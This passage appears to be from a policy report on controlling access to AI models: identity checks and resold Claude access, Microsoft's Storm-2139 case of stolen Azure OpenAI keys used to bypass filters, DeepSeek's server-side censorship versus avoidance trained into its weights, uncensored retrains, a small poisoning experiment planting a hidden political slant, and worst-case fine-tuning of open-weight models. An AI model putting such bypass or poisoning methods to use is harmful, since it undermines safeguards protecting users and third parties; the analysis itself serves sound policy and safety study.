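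Nobody knows *b* and *h* precisely, and the formula assumes that the impostor couldn't do the same harm without the tier. It still shows why a check that is good enough to enforce a country block may not be good enough to unlock exploit-writing functions.

Resale also makes misuse harder to recognise. A request to find a weakness in a server looks normal when it comes from a security company that the provider has approved for that work. If an employee lends out the company's account, the borrower's requests look just as normal. A stolen or shared API key has the same effect.

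Providers have far fewer vetted customers than ordinary ones, so they can examine each more closely. They also know what each customer said it would do, so they can notice when a hospital's security team starts testing a foreign power company's network. Vetted customers have a contract and a reputation to lose. The limits and monitoring that OpenAI keeps for Daybreak Blue protect against borrowed accounts as well as dishonest customers.

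The published reports about Ant and ByteDance concern Claude Code and ordinary subscriptions, not a vetted tier. They still show weak points that a vetted tier would share. A large organisation may let employees in several countries use one corporate account, and customers may get access through a cloud company instead of directly from the developer.

### The American order on foreign nationals

A US government order in June 2026 restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*. The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, American Banker reports. Anthropic hadn't checked its users' nationalities, and the order led it to switch off both models worldwide.

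Anthropic had asked only some users for documents, so it probably had no quick way to tell American citizens from other users. Location would not have been a reliable guide to citizenship, because many foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. If Anthropic had known every customer's nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans, but it would have had to turn away foreign nationals living in the United States, such as a French doctor in Boston.

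A provider that holds identity records can apply narrower restrictions, and governments can demand that it do so. Whether this is an improvement depends on the restriction.

### The case for customer identification rules

Banks must establish who their customers are under rules often called "know your customer". A similar duty for AI providers might apply to every user, to heavy users of the API, or only to those who want functions that could cause serious harm.

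The best argument for a legal duty is that a provider loses customers by acting alone. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* quotes users who called the April checks a "dealbreaker" and said they would switch to competitors, since ChatGPT and Gemini did not require such documents for standard use. Inc. Russia reports that many Russians who lost access to Claude moved to OpenAI subscriptions, although OpenAI does not serve Russia either. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of being strict and make it harder for people excluded by one provider to move to another.

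Identity checks would also make bans last longer. A provider that knows who owns an account can refuse that person a new one after a ban, and can link accounts that share an owner. This matters most against large networks, which can otherwise replace closed accounts easily. Honest customers would also benefit, because proof of identity would help them contest a mistaken flag.

A law could require the companies to do more than they now volunteer, such as stating the reason for a closure, setting a deadline for appeals and publishing error rates. Anthropic had released no total for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of its bans were mistaken.

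### Privacy, exclusion and cost

Identity records are sensitive, and linking them to a chatbot account makes them more so, because people ask chatbots about illness, debt, sex and politics. If those conversations are tied to a passport, a data leak or a court order could expose a named person. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that chatbots have so far let people write under pseudonyms. It also raises the legal status of facial data, which Illinois law protects as biometric information.

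Persona holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them or train its models on them, although its staff can open the records to review an appeal. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page allowed Persona to use the data to improve its own fraud prevention, even though Anthropic promised higher on the same page that it used the data only to confirm a user's identity. The later version limits Anthropic's partners to using the data for "verification and fraud prevention", which is still slightly broader than that promise.

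A provider could enforce a country rule without collecting names, just as it could check ages without them. It would need only a trusted issuer's confirmation that each customer lives in a supported country. But this would do little to stop banned customers from returning unless the provider also received a lasting identifier for each person.

The second objection is that identity checks exclude legitimate users. According to its page, Anthropic accepts physical IDs from "most countries" and rejects digital IDs, temporary paper documents and expired ones. Those rules make forgery harder, but they also turn away a refugee with temporary papers, or someone whose passport expired while her country's consulate was closed. If the issuing country counts against a user, the check also excludes emigrants, some of whom left because they opposed the government the restriction targets.

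Identity checks burden honest users more than large resellers. An honest user who is asked for identification gives up some privacy and time, and may lose work if the check fails. EconoTimes cites posts of 11 November in which users reported new identity requests and some said that their work in Claude Code had stopped. A large reseller can treat the fee for a stand-in as a business expense. A duty to check every user would also be harder on smaller AI companies than on Anthropic, which had $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

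These objections are strongest against checking everyone. Someone who wants help with a letter gains nothing from showing a passport, and the provider's ordinary filters already deal with most of what she could misuse. The case for checks is much stronger for functions like those in Daybreak Blue, where the provider can explain what the customer gets in return and a mistake could harm other people. Checks limited to such functions would not stop a laboratory in Beijing from collecting ordinary programming answers. To prevent that, providers would still have to link suspicious accounts to one another and accept that some permitted customers will look suspicious.

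## The theft of Azure OpenAI access by Storm-2139

Resellers, stand-ins and shell companies all need accounts opened for the purpose. A thief who steals an existing customer's API key does not, because the customer has already passed the provider's checks. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of stealing keys to its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud computers. Microsoft says the group, which it calls Storm-2139, resold the access, and that its members and customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

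Nearly all public information about the group comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its filings and did not name the celebrities. That protects the people pictured but prevents outsiders from checking how many images there were or what they showed.

### How the thieves got the keys

Azure customers must give their name, location and contact details, and Microsoft decides who is eligible for the OpenAI service. A customer's software can then authenticate with only a key, a string of 52 letters and numbers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

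In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a January 2025 post from Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, Masada wrote that the group used credentials left exposed on public websites. But Microsoft says in its complaint that it doesn't know precisely how the group obtained all the keys. Programmers sometimes leave working keys in code they publish, and data breaches expose others. Microsoft found evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data.

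Microsoft had advised customers to replace their keys regularly or, for important systems, to switch to a sign-in method that doesn't rely on a single secret. But most Azure services used keys by default, so the security of customers who never changed the setting depended on keeping a key private.

The complaint does not estimate how many AI keys thieves hold, and Microsoft's figures from other cases cover stolen credentials of every kind. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a program for stealing passwords and financial data that infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. A phishing service, which tricks people into typing their passwords into fake pages, stole at least 5,000 Microsoft 365 logins in 94 countries from July 2024. Another phishing service had an estimated 96,000 victims between 2023 and early 2026. Some of these victims probably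 had access to paid AI services, but the figures don't show how many. The figures also leave out keys that programmers published by mistake.

### Makers, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published with the amended complaint on 27 February 2025, divides the group into three roles. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the images. The providers ran intermediaries that used stolen keys to pass users' requests to Azure. Microsoft alleges that the group also tried to weaken Azure's content filters. Chinese transfer stations relay requests in a similar way, but mostly through accounts that their suppliers opened.

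By February, Microsoft had identified four of the ten people it sued:

| Person | Apparent location | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Iran | Controlled the site and code store that distributed the group's software, and had stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen | Hong Kong | Had a version of the intermediary for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak | United Kingdom | Had stolen credentials and an intermediary for Azure and several other companies' AI services |
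| Phát Phùng Tấn | Vietnam | The same as Krysiak |
| Unnamed | Austria | Had links to a website that formed part of the infrastructure |
| Four unnamed users | Not given | Made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities |
| Three unnamed users | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Gained unlawful access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules |

Microsoft also identified someone in Illinois who had access to the intermediary software, but dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It says another member of the group lives in Florida.

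Microsoft's descriptions of the four named people are inconsistent. In its post, Microsoft calls them the "primary developers" of the tools, but its diagram of the group lists only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. In the complaint, Microsoft accuses Yuen of supplying the technology and belonging to a criminal enterprise, but leaves him out of the claims about breaking into Azure's computers.

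The sales are less well documented than the roles. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports an anonymous tip to Microsoft's lawyers about a seller charging more than $100 for Azure access. An email that Microsoft published mentions an intermediary with over 3,500 users. Neither figure is reliable, because people who wrote to the lawyers were often trying to shift blame to others.

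### Why the customer checks pass

Suppose an engineering firm in Ohio uses Azure to summarise technical reports, and one of its programmers publishes its API key by mistake. A man in another country buys access from a reseller who has the key, and asks for a fake nude picture of an actress. Azure receives the request with a valid key. The account's name, address, payment method and eligibility details are all true, but they describe the engineering firm, not the man who made the request.

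A payment card check might expose someone who uses a VPN to get past a country block, but it can't expose someone using a firm's stolen key, because the firm would pass the check. That person also doesn't need someone else to pose for an identity-check selfie, unless the provider asks for one each time someone uses the key.

| | False account | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Details on file | Untrue, or those of a paid stand-in | True, but they belong to the victim |
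| Identity check | Someone has to pass it for the thief | The victim passed it earlier |
| Who pays for the use | The account's operator, or the owner of a stolen card | The victim, at least at first |
| Who receives a warning about abuse | The account's operator | The victim |
| Effect of cutting off access | Ends the false account | Also interrupts the victim's own software |

The complaint shows how a customer whose access was stolen could also be suspected of the abuse. Azure's filters sort both prompts and answers by how hateful, sexual or violent they are, and by whether they encourage self-harm. Microsoft also watches for accounts that produce such material repeatedly. If its reviewers confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. In the example, Microsoft would email the engineering firm about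 the pornography, and the firm might first learn of the theft that way.

The firm would also get the bill, because Azure charges most customers for what they use. Microsoft alleges that the group knew its activity would drain the victims' balances. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for how their own users behave, but a thief isn't obviously one of the firm's users. Microsoft doesn't state in the complaint whether it refunded the victims.

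Microsoft lets only approved customers take full control of their content filters, so this control depends on an attribute of the customer, as other restrictions depend on country or age. Anyone who stole an approved customer's key would get that customer's filter settings, which could be looser than the standard filters that apply to other customers. Microsoft does not allege that this happened.

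Three of the seven users still unnamed in the complaint made nothing prohibited, and this kind of use is harder to detect. Microsoft noticed the thefts because someone was generating forbidden content with customers' keys. If everyone with a stolen key had asked only for permitted images, such as landscapes, the filters would have caught nothing, and the only signs would have been a larger bill or requests unlike the customer's usual ones. Microsoft found these three users while investigating people who made harmful images, so the proportion of such users among all buyers of stolen access could be much higher.

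The most promising checks compare a request with the real customer's habits. For example, OpenAI lets customers tie a key to registered network addresses. Unlike a country block, this would reject a thief who is in an allowed country but not on the customer's network. But it also rejects the customer's own staff if the company changes its network and forgets to update the list, which may be why many customers never set one up.

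### Cancelling the keys

Microsoft dates the group's misuse of its service from at least July to September 2024 and says it would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials. Masada wrote that the company revoked the group's access "upon discovery", but Microsoft describes transmissions over more than seven weeks, from 26 July to at least 17 September. Microsoft may have found the stolen keys one after another, or left some working while it investigated. Neither Masada nor the complaint explains why the transmissions went on for that long.

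The delay matters because thieves can replace lost keys. If they obtain *r* new keys a week and each works for *T* weeks before the provider cancels it, they have *rT* working keys on average. Thieves who steal five keys a week therefore have about 35 at any time if each lasts seven weeks. If the provider cancels each key within a day, they usually have none or one, and the people buying access from them face constant interruptions. The provider can shorten *T* by detecting misuse faster, and its legitimate customers can shorten it by changing their keys every month, whether or not they suspect theft.

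Cancelling a key is less drastic than closing an account, since the customer can install a new key. But software that uses the old key stops working until someone updates it, which could cause an outage during working hours for a company that answers customers' questions through Azure. A provider therefore has some reason to confirm a theft before cancelling a key, even though each day of waiting adds to the victim's bill.

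Logs are more useful for confirming a theft than for identifying the thief. Microsoft stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, separated by customer, so it can see what someone made with a particular key. Those records can be traced to the victim and to the intermediary's computer, but not necessarily to the person who typed the request. Microsoft believes the scheme began before July 2024, but by the time it discovered the scheme, ordinary storage would have kept nothing from before late June. Some approved customers, such as those handling confidential data, have Microsoft turn the storage off. If a thief used one of their keys, Microsoft would have no stored prompts, although it would presumably still have billing records.

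Cancelling Azure keys also does not protect other providers. Microsoft alleges that Krysiak and Tấn had intermediaries for several companies' AI services, and that Yuen had one for Google's. A buyer who lost access to one company's models could move to another's unless the providers told each other about the stolen keys.

### The lawsuit

Microsoft filed its case in the federal court for eastern Virginia on 19 December 2024, and Judge Michael Nachmanoff authorised the company to seize a website it considered essential to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The case became public on 10 January 2025. The court had also issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which prohibit conduct while a case continues.

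Most of the defendants lived outside the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia had power over them. One of its arguments was that the group used two web domains whose registries, the organisations that keep the master list of names with a given ending, were both based in Reston, Virginia. This probably also made the seizure practical, because an American registry can stop a site's name from leading to it, even when a court can't easily make someone in Iran take the site down.

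In several of its legal claims, Microsoft argues that its Azure software is a copyrighted work, that the key system controls access to it, and that using a stolen key breaks the American law against getting around such controls. Microsoft says it could seek $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million, on each of two claims under that law. A defendant might reply that a valid key opens the system as Microsoft designed it to. Other claims, such as unauthorised access to computers, don't depend on copyright and seem to fit theft better.

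Microsoft says that cancelling credentials ended the misuse of Azure in September, three months before it sued. But the sellers still had their software and websites and could have started again with new keys. Microsoft alleges that they kept sending communications in support of the scheme until at least January 2025, the month it announced the seizure. The seizure made it harder for them to reach buyers, and the lawsuit gave Microsoft legal means to identify the defendants.

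It also set members of the group against each other. In their chat channels, they speculated about who the unidentified defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Microsoft takes this as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The accusations gave it leads, but some members responded by publishing the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs, which suggests they had not been frightened into stopping. Microsoft has given no figures on whether thefts of Azure keys fell after the case.

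An earlier case provides better evidence. Microsoft says that a Vietnamese group it calls Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure and improved its own detection, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Because the two measures came together, nobody can tell how much of the fall the seizure caused. The figure also covers only new accounts, so it doesn't measure the use of stolen keys.

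In several other cases, an official called a court monitor has let Microsoft act against replacement websites as they appear, without starting again in court. Microsoft doesn't mention a monitor for Storm-2139, so it might have to return to the judge if the sellers opened a new site under another name.

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities in the United States and abroad. Its history of the Digital Crimes Unit's cases through June 2026 lists the seizure of the group's domains but no arrest, settlement or judgment. A criminal investigation could still be secret, and a civil case can end without an announcement. Some of Microsoft's other cases took more than a year to reach a criminal court. For example, it seized a phishing group's websites in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced the members to two to three years in prison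 in February 2026. British prosecutors could act on a referral about a UK resident, but Microsoft is much less likely to get help from Iran.

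## DeepSeek as a website and as a download

Requests made with a stolen key still go to the provider's computers, where the provider's filters run. DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, runs a chatbot and an API, but it also publishes the weights of the models behind them, so people can run the models on other computers. Its main releases are V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024; R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; R1-0528, an update of R1; and V4, the 2026 generation, which comes in Pro and Flash versions.

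People can therefore ask the same model the same question in several places to separate what DeepSeek's service does from what the model does. Chinese politics is the best subject for this comparison because DeepSeek's models often avoid questions about it that other developers' models answer.

| Where the model runs | DeepSeek's filter | Refusals and slants from training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website, app or API | Runs | Present |
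| Another company's computers | Does not run, but the host may add its own | Present, unless the host has retrained the model |
| The user's own computer | Does not run | Present, unless someone has retrained the model |

### The filter on DeepSeek's own service

Early testers could see the filter working. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that the chatbot avoided questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and deleted its own answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this to software on DeepSeek's servers that monitors prompts and answers and interrupts or overwrites text on sensitive subjects. An answer that appears and then vanishes is better evidence of a separate filter than a refusal is, because the model must have written the text before something else removed it.

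DeepSeek has a legal reason to filter. Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and to avoid inciting subversion, as Taiwan News notes in its account of a US congressional committee report.

Those accounts describe examples, whereas Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, counted cases on DeepSeek's API. They asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. The API rejected four prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for eight others. The error message must have come from DeepSeek's service, since the model had written nothing. The blank replies could have come from the filter or a technical fault. None of the 20 harmless comparison topics came back blank, but at a rate of eight in 646, or about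 one in 80, a sample of 20 would probably have contained no blanks anyway.

Such counts can understate how much a filter blocks, because the model may refuse first. Suppose a downloaded copy refuses 60 of 100 questions, and the website's filter alone would block 70, including 55 of those 60. Website users would get no answer to 75 questions. A tester who compares the website with the downloaded copy would attribute only 15 of those to the filter.

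The filter is easier to see when the model itself rarely refuses. Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave clear refusals to only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions when researchers ran the published model, but the company's web chat was much stricter with the same model.

### What remains in the weights

The QwQ comparison comes from Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, which is mainly about R1. They wanted to distinguish political avoidance from refusals that most companies' models share, such as refusing to help build a weapon. An existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was little use for this. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many were harmful requests with a Chinese setting.

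The team drew up 96 sensitive subjects, largely from the same archive that Qiu and colleagues used, and had GPT-4o write questions about them. They added questions people had posted on Twitter and Reddit. They discarded any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept the ones it avoided. This left about 10,030 questions in English.

R1 refused outright in under 3% of these cases. In the rest it gave a stock passage favourable to China. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by stating that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

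The team kept only the questions that R1 avoided, so the collection can't be used to measure how often R1 avoids questions. A second test measured this for the 96 subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each subject, and R1 avoided all 30 on 66 subjects and more than 90% of them on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine.

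Naseh and colleagues then used the original collection to compare languages and models:

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions avoided |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100%, because of how the team chose them |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3 on Microsoft's Azure, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1, English | 0.15–0.30% |

The collection includes only questions that R1 avoided, which favors the models in the lower rows. For example, it leaves out any question that V3 avoids and R1 answers. Even so, the gap between R1 and V3 is probably too wide for selection alone to explain. V3's outright refusals were mostly about Tiananmen. The differences between languages suggest that DeepSeek trained the avoidance mainly in Chinese and English.

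DeepSeek made the six smaller models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The smaller models hardly learned to avoid questions, so few of those examples can have shown R1 doing so. A further experiment shows that a small number would have been enough to teach them. The team added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The resulting model avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to avoid other Chinese subjects too. Its scores on three maths and science tests barely changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not notice the avoidance.

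### Why the studies disagree

Qiu and colleagues found much less avoidance in R1. Besides the 12 blocked or blank replies, there were 72 topics out of 646 (about 11%) where R1's reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but its answer contained none of them. They suggest that *R1dacted* found more because it tested distilled models, which might be more strictly moderated, but its high rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models avoided almost nothing.

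Differences between the studies' measures explain more. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as suppressed only if every keyword was missing, so a stock passage about Taiwan would not count if it contained the word "Taiwan". They also used every topic in their list, while Naseh and colleagues kept only the questions that R1 had avoided.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler changes. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's answer as what R1 should have written, and compared it with R1's actual answer. R1 used words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective" less often. This is weak evidence of suppression by itself, because V3 is a different model and would phrase the same opinion differently. The pattern across subjects is stronger evidence, since answers went off topic most often on policing and the courts, politics, and history, and never on the environment or technology.

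Since that audit used only DeepSeek's API, it cannot show whether the weights or the service produced the 72 off-topic answers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, R1 on Amazon's cloud, and six other models. They then measured how much each set of answers differed from the rest. Only the answers from R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out.

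On its own, that result would suggest that DeepSeek's service causes nearly all the avoidance, which is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*. Both could still be right. GPT-4o wrote the questions for the Amazon comparison, and nobody checked that R1 would avoid them, so they may have been milder. The test also looks for a difference across the whole set, so a copy that went wrong on a few questions might not reach the threshold. Amazon may also run the model with different settings. Sending the *R1dacted* questions to both services would show which explanation is correct.

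### How often the models repeat official claims

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models. CAISI tested the models with 190 open questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

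The multiple makes the difference sound larger than the underlying rates do. V3.1 repeated 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models repeated 2–3% (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). These rates are far below those in *R1dacted*, partly because a model can avoid a question without repeating any of the narratives.

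In December 2025, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with roughly 26% of the party's talking points. This figure isn't comparable with the September ones because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) also found R1-0528 more prone to slogans than the first R1, which had at least tried to answer some sensitive questions in depth.

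When a hosted service replaces a model with a stricter one, all its users get the stricter one. People who had already downloaded the first R1 could keep it.

CAISI's choice of narratives deserves scrutiny because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the September findings to declare that "American AI dominates". CAISI reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it downloaded the weights of the DeepSeek models it used for comparison and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests through DeepSeek's API might give different results. If CAISI also ran the models this way in 2025, its figures are for the weights without the website's filter.

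### Tests of DeepSeek V4

CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 but published results only on capability and cost. Other researchers have tested how V4 handles topics related to China.

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts. The main test used claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets were spreading. V4 Pro wrote posts that kept or strengthened the claim 61.7% of the time, and V4 Flash did so 66.6% of the time. As a control, the team compared harmless political claims with factually grounded claims critical of China. V4 Flash was 78 percentage points less likely to write posts for the claims critical of China, so it wrote at most 22% of them. V4 Pro was 55 points less likely, so it wrote at most 45%.

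The team accessed all the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, so the drop could come from V4's weights, the hosting company's filter, or both.

The company CTGT compared V4 Flash with a model it had trained on V4 Flash's answers. It used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and had models from four American laboratories judge the replies. V4 Flash refused the sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China, and the new model mostly did not, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. For example, V4 Flash replied that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model wrote that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

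This fits what happened with the models distilled from R1. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so the training examples may have contained little about Chinese politics. It tested only one pair of models and does not know why the avoidance failed to carry over. The result is useful to companies that want a cheap model without DeepSeek's politics. CTGT builds customised models for such companies, though it says the ones it sells do not use Chinese models.

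*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured how much more often models refused political requests than other requests, and found no clear difference between Chinese-developed models as a group and American ones. But for the same kind of political activity, the Chinese-developed models refused about 62 points more often when it concerned China than when it took place abroad. A tester who only counted refusals of general political questions could miss this difference.

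### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, used R1's published weights to make a version without the political censorship. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence, and published its weights too. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on those prompts.

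The retraining achieved its main purpose. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, and it avoided none of them.

To compare the accuracy of the two versions of R1, the team used its own technique to get the original to answer 600 of the questions. Two OpenAI models then judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. One preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. If the two versions were equally accurate, a 58% preference over 600 pairs would be very unlikely.

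In one answer, R1 1776 made two errors about the dissident Qin Yongmin, describing him as a student leader of the 1989 protests and as a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter.

The comparison has weaknesses. The judges were language models, which can also be wrong about Chinese dissidents, and preferring one answer to another does not show how many errors either contains. Naseh and colleagues were also comparing R1 1776 with their own way of getting answers from R1, so they had some interest in the outcome. In a further test, GPT-4.1 found the original R1's answers closer to o3-mini's in about 70% of cases, but an answer can resemble an OpenAI model's without being neutral.

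Evidence on R1 1776's other abilities comes mainly from Perplexity, which reported that the model kept R1's reasoning and benchmark performance. *Six misconceptions about large language models* also describes retrained versions of R1 as keeping their reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues' finding on accuracy does not contradict this, because they tested only the questions about China, and a model can keep its skill at mathematics while becoming less reliable on the subjects it was retrained on.

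### What a government block reaches

Italy blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, less than two years after the country's data protection authority had stopped ChatGPT. Data handling is a more pressing concern with DeepSeek than with ChatGPT. Under DeepSeek's privacy policy, users' data, including their prompts, goes to servers in China unless they run the model themselves, according to a news report quoted in the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses the app of "siphoning" Americans' data to China and of covertly censoring information.

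A block on the app stops this flow for everyone who gives up on DeepSeek or moves to another service. Those who still want the model can reach it in different ways, and the block affects each of them differently:

| What an Italian does after the block | Where the prompts go | DeepSeek's filter | Slants in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses DeepSeek's own service through a VPN | DeepSeek, in China | Applies | Apply |
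| Uses a copy on another company's computers | The other company | Does not apply | Apply, unless the company has retrained the model |
| Runs a downloaded copy | Nowhere | Does not apply | Apply, unless someone has retrained the model |

Only the VPN user defeats the purpose of a privacy order. The other two still use the model but no longer send their questions to DeepSeek, which is what a data protection authority would want. A government that blocked the app to keep Chinese political slants away from its citizens would object to all three, because any copy of R1 includes the slants in its weights.

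Few people will run the full R1 model at home, because its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the computer needs to hold them in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. CAISI used Nvidia's data-centre chips to run V4 Pro. The smallest model distilled from R1 has 1.5 billion parameters and would fit on an ordinary laptop, but it is much less capable. So an app block affects casual users far more than companies and researchers. According to CAISI, worldwide downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, while the app was blocked in Italy, but that figure does not show how many of the downloads came from Italy.

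The block also gives Italy less influence over DeepSeek than it had over OpenAI in 2023, because Italians can get a DeepSeek model without the company's cooperation.

American officials have debated going further and restricting the models themselves. Albergotti reports that they fear Chinese influence on users' views and hidden backdoors that could leak information, though nobody has produced solid evidence of such backdoors. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told him that CTGT's results made her question whether a ban makes sense, since the models are "raw materials".

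### Hosts as new access points

Most people who use DeepSeek's models outside DeepSeek's own service will do so through a host, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The host has the powers that DeepSeek gave up when it published the weights, including refusing customers and logging their prompts. European regulators can also make demands more easily of a company with offices and customers in Europe than of one in Hangzhou.

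Each host has these powers only over its own customers. If one host refuses a customer or filters an answer, the customer can go to another that runs the same weights. Neither DeepSeek nor any single host can set a rule that binds all the hosts. Claude is different because every authorised seller depends on Anthropic.

People who use DeepSeek's models through another host have to trust that host instead of DeepSeek. Like a reseller, a host can alter a model without changing its name. The Taiwan experiment shows how little training it would take to add a slant that ordinary tests of ability would miss. To check for one, a user who moved to a host to avoid DeepSeek's politics would need to compare the host's answers with those of a copy whose origin she could verify.

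### Free expression and harm

In most of the cases so far, getting past a control let someone do harm or break a company's rules. DeepSeek's political filter instead protects a government from criticism. A copy without the filter is valuable to a student in Chengdu who wants to know what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and she harms nobody by reading the answer. Human Rights in China points out that people in the country may use only approved AI services, so they can't simply switch to a foreign chatbot. A downloaded copy also creates no record of her question on a company's servers.

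Access does not guarantee an accurate answer. The downloaded R1 would probably give her the official line. R1 1776 would answer but might get the details wrong, as it did with Qin Yongmin. The mistakes that retraining introduced matter more for her than for someone in Rome who can use a library, because she cannot look up other sources and is less able to notice them.

Anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, a point Albergotti makes about CTGT's results. The freedom to retrain also helps propagandists. V4 already wrote most of the posts that Quelle and colleagues requested in support of state-backed claims, and a host that removed every remaining political restriction would help a government's influence campaign as readily as a dissident.

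Whether a filter is worth keeping depends on whom it protects. A filter against weapons advice protects people outside the conversation, while DeepSeek's filter on Tiananmen mainly protects the Chinese government from its own citizens' questions. Nothing in the software separates the two kinds, so whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to keep each one.

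## Safeguards inside downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how people use the copies, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer's best chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before publication. It can test how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it for misuse, then decide whether to publish, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

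OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. That same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) described models trained on text that the researchers had filtered to remove dangerous biology. They worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models; and the University of Oxford.

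### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all OpenAI employees, object that an attacker can change the model before using it. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested it. They did not publish the modified versions.

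They considered an attacker with technical skill, specialist training data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. A novice could not do this training, but could use a modified copy that someone else had shared.

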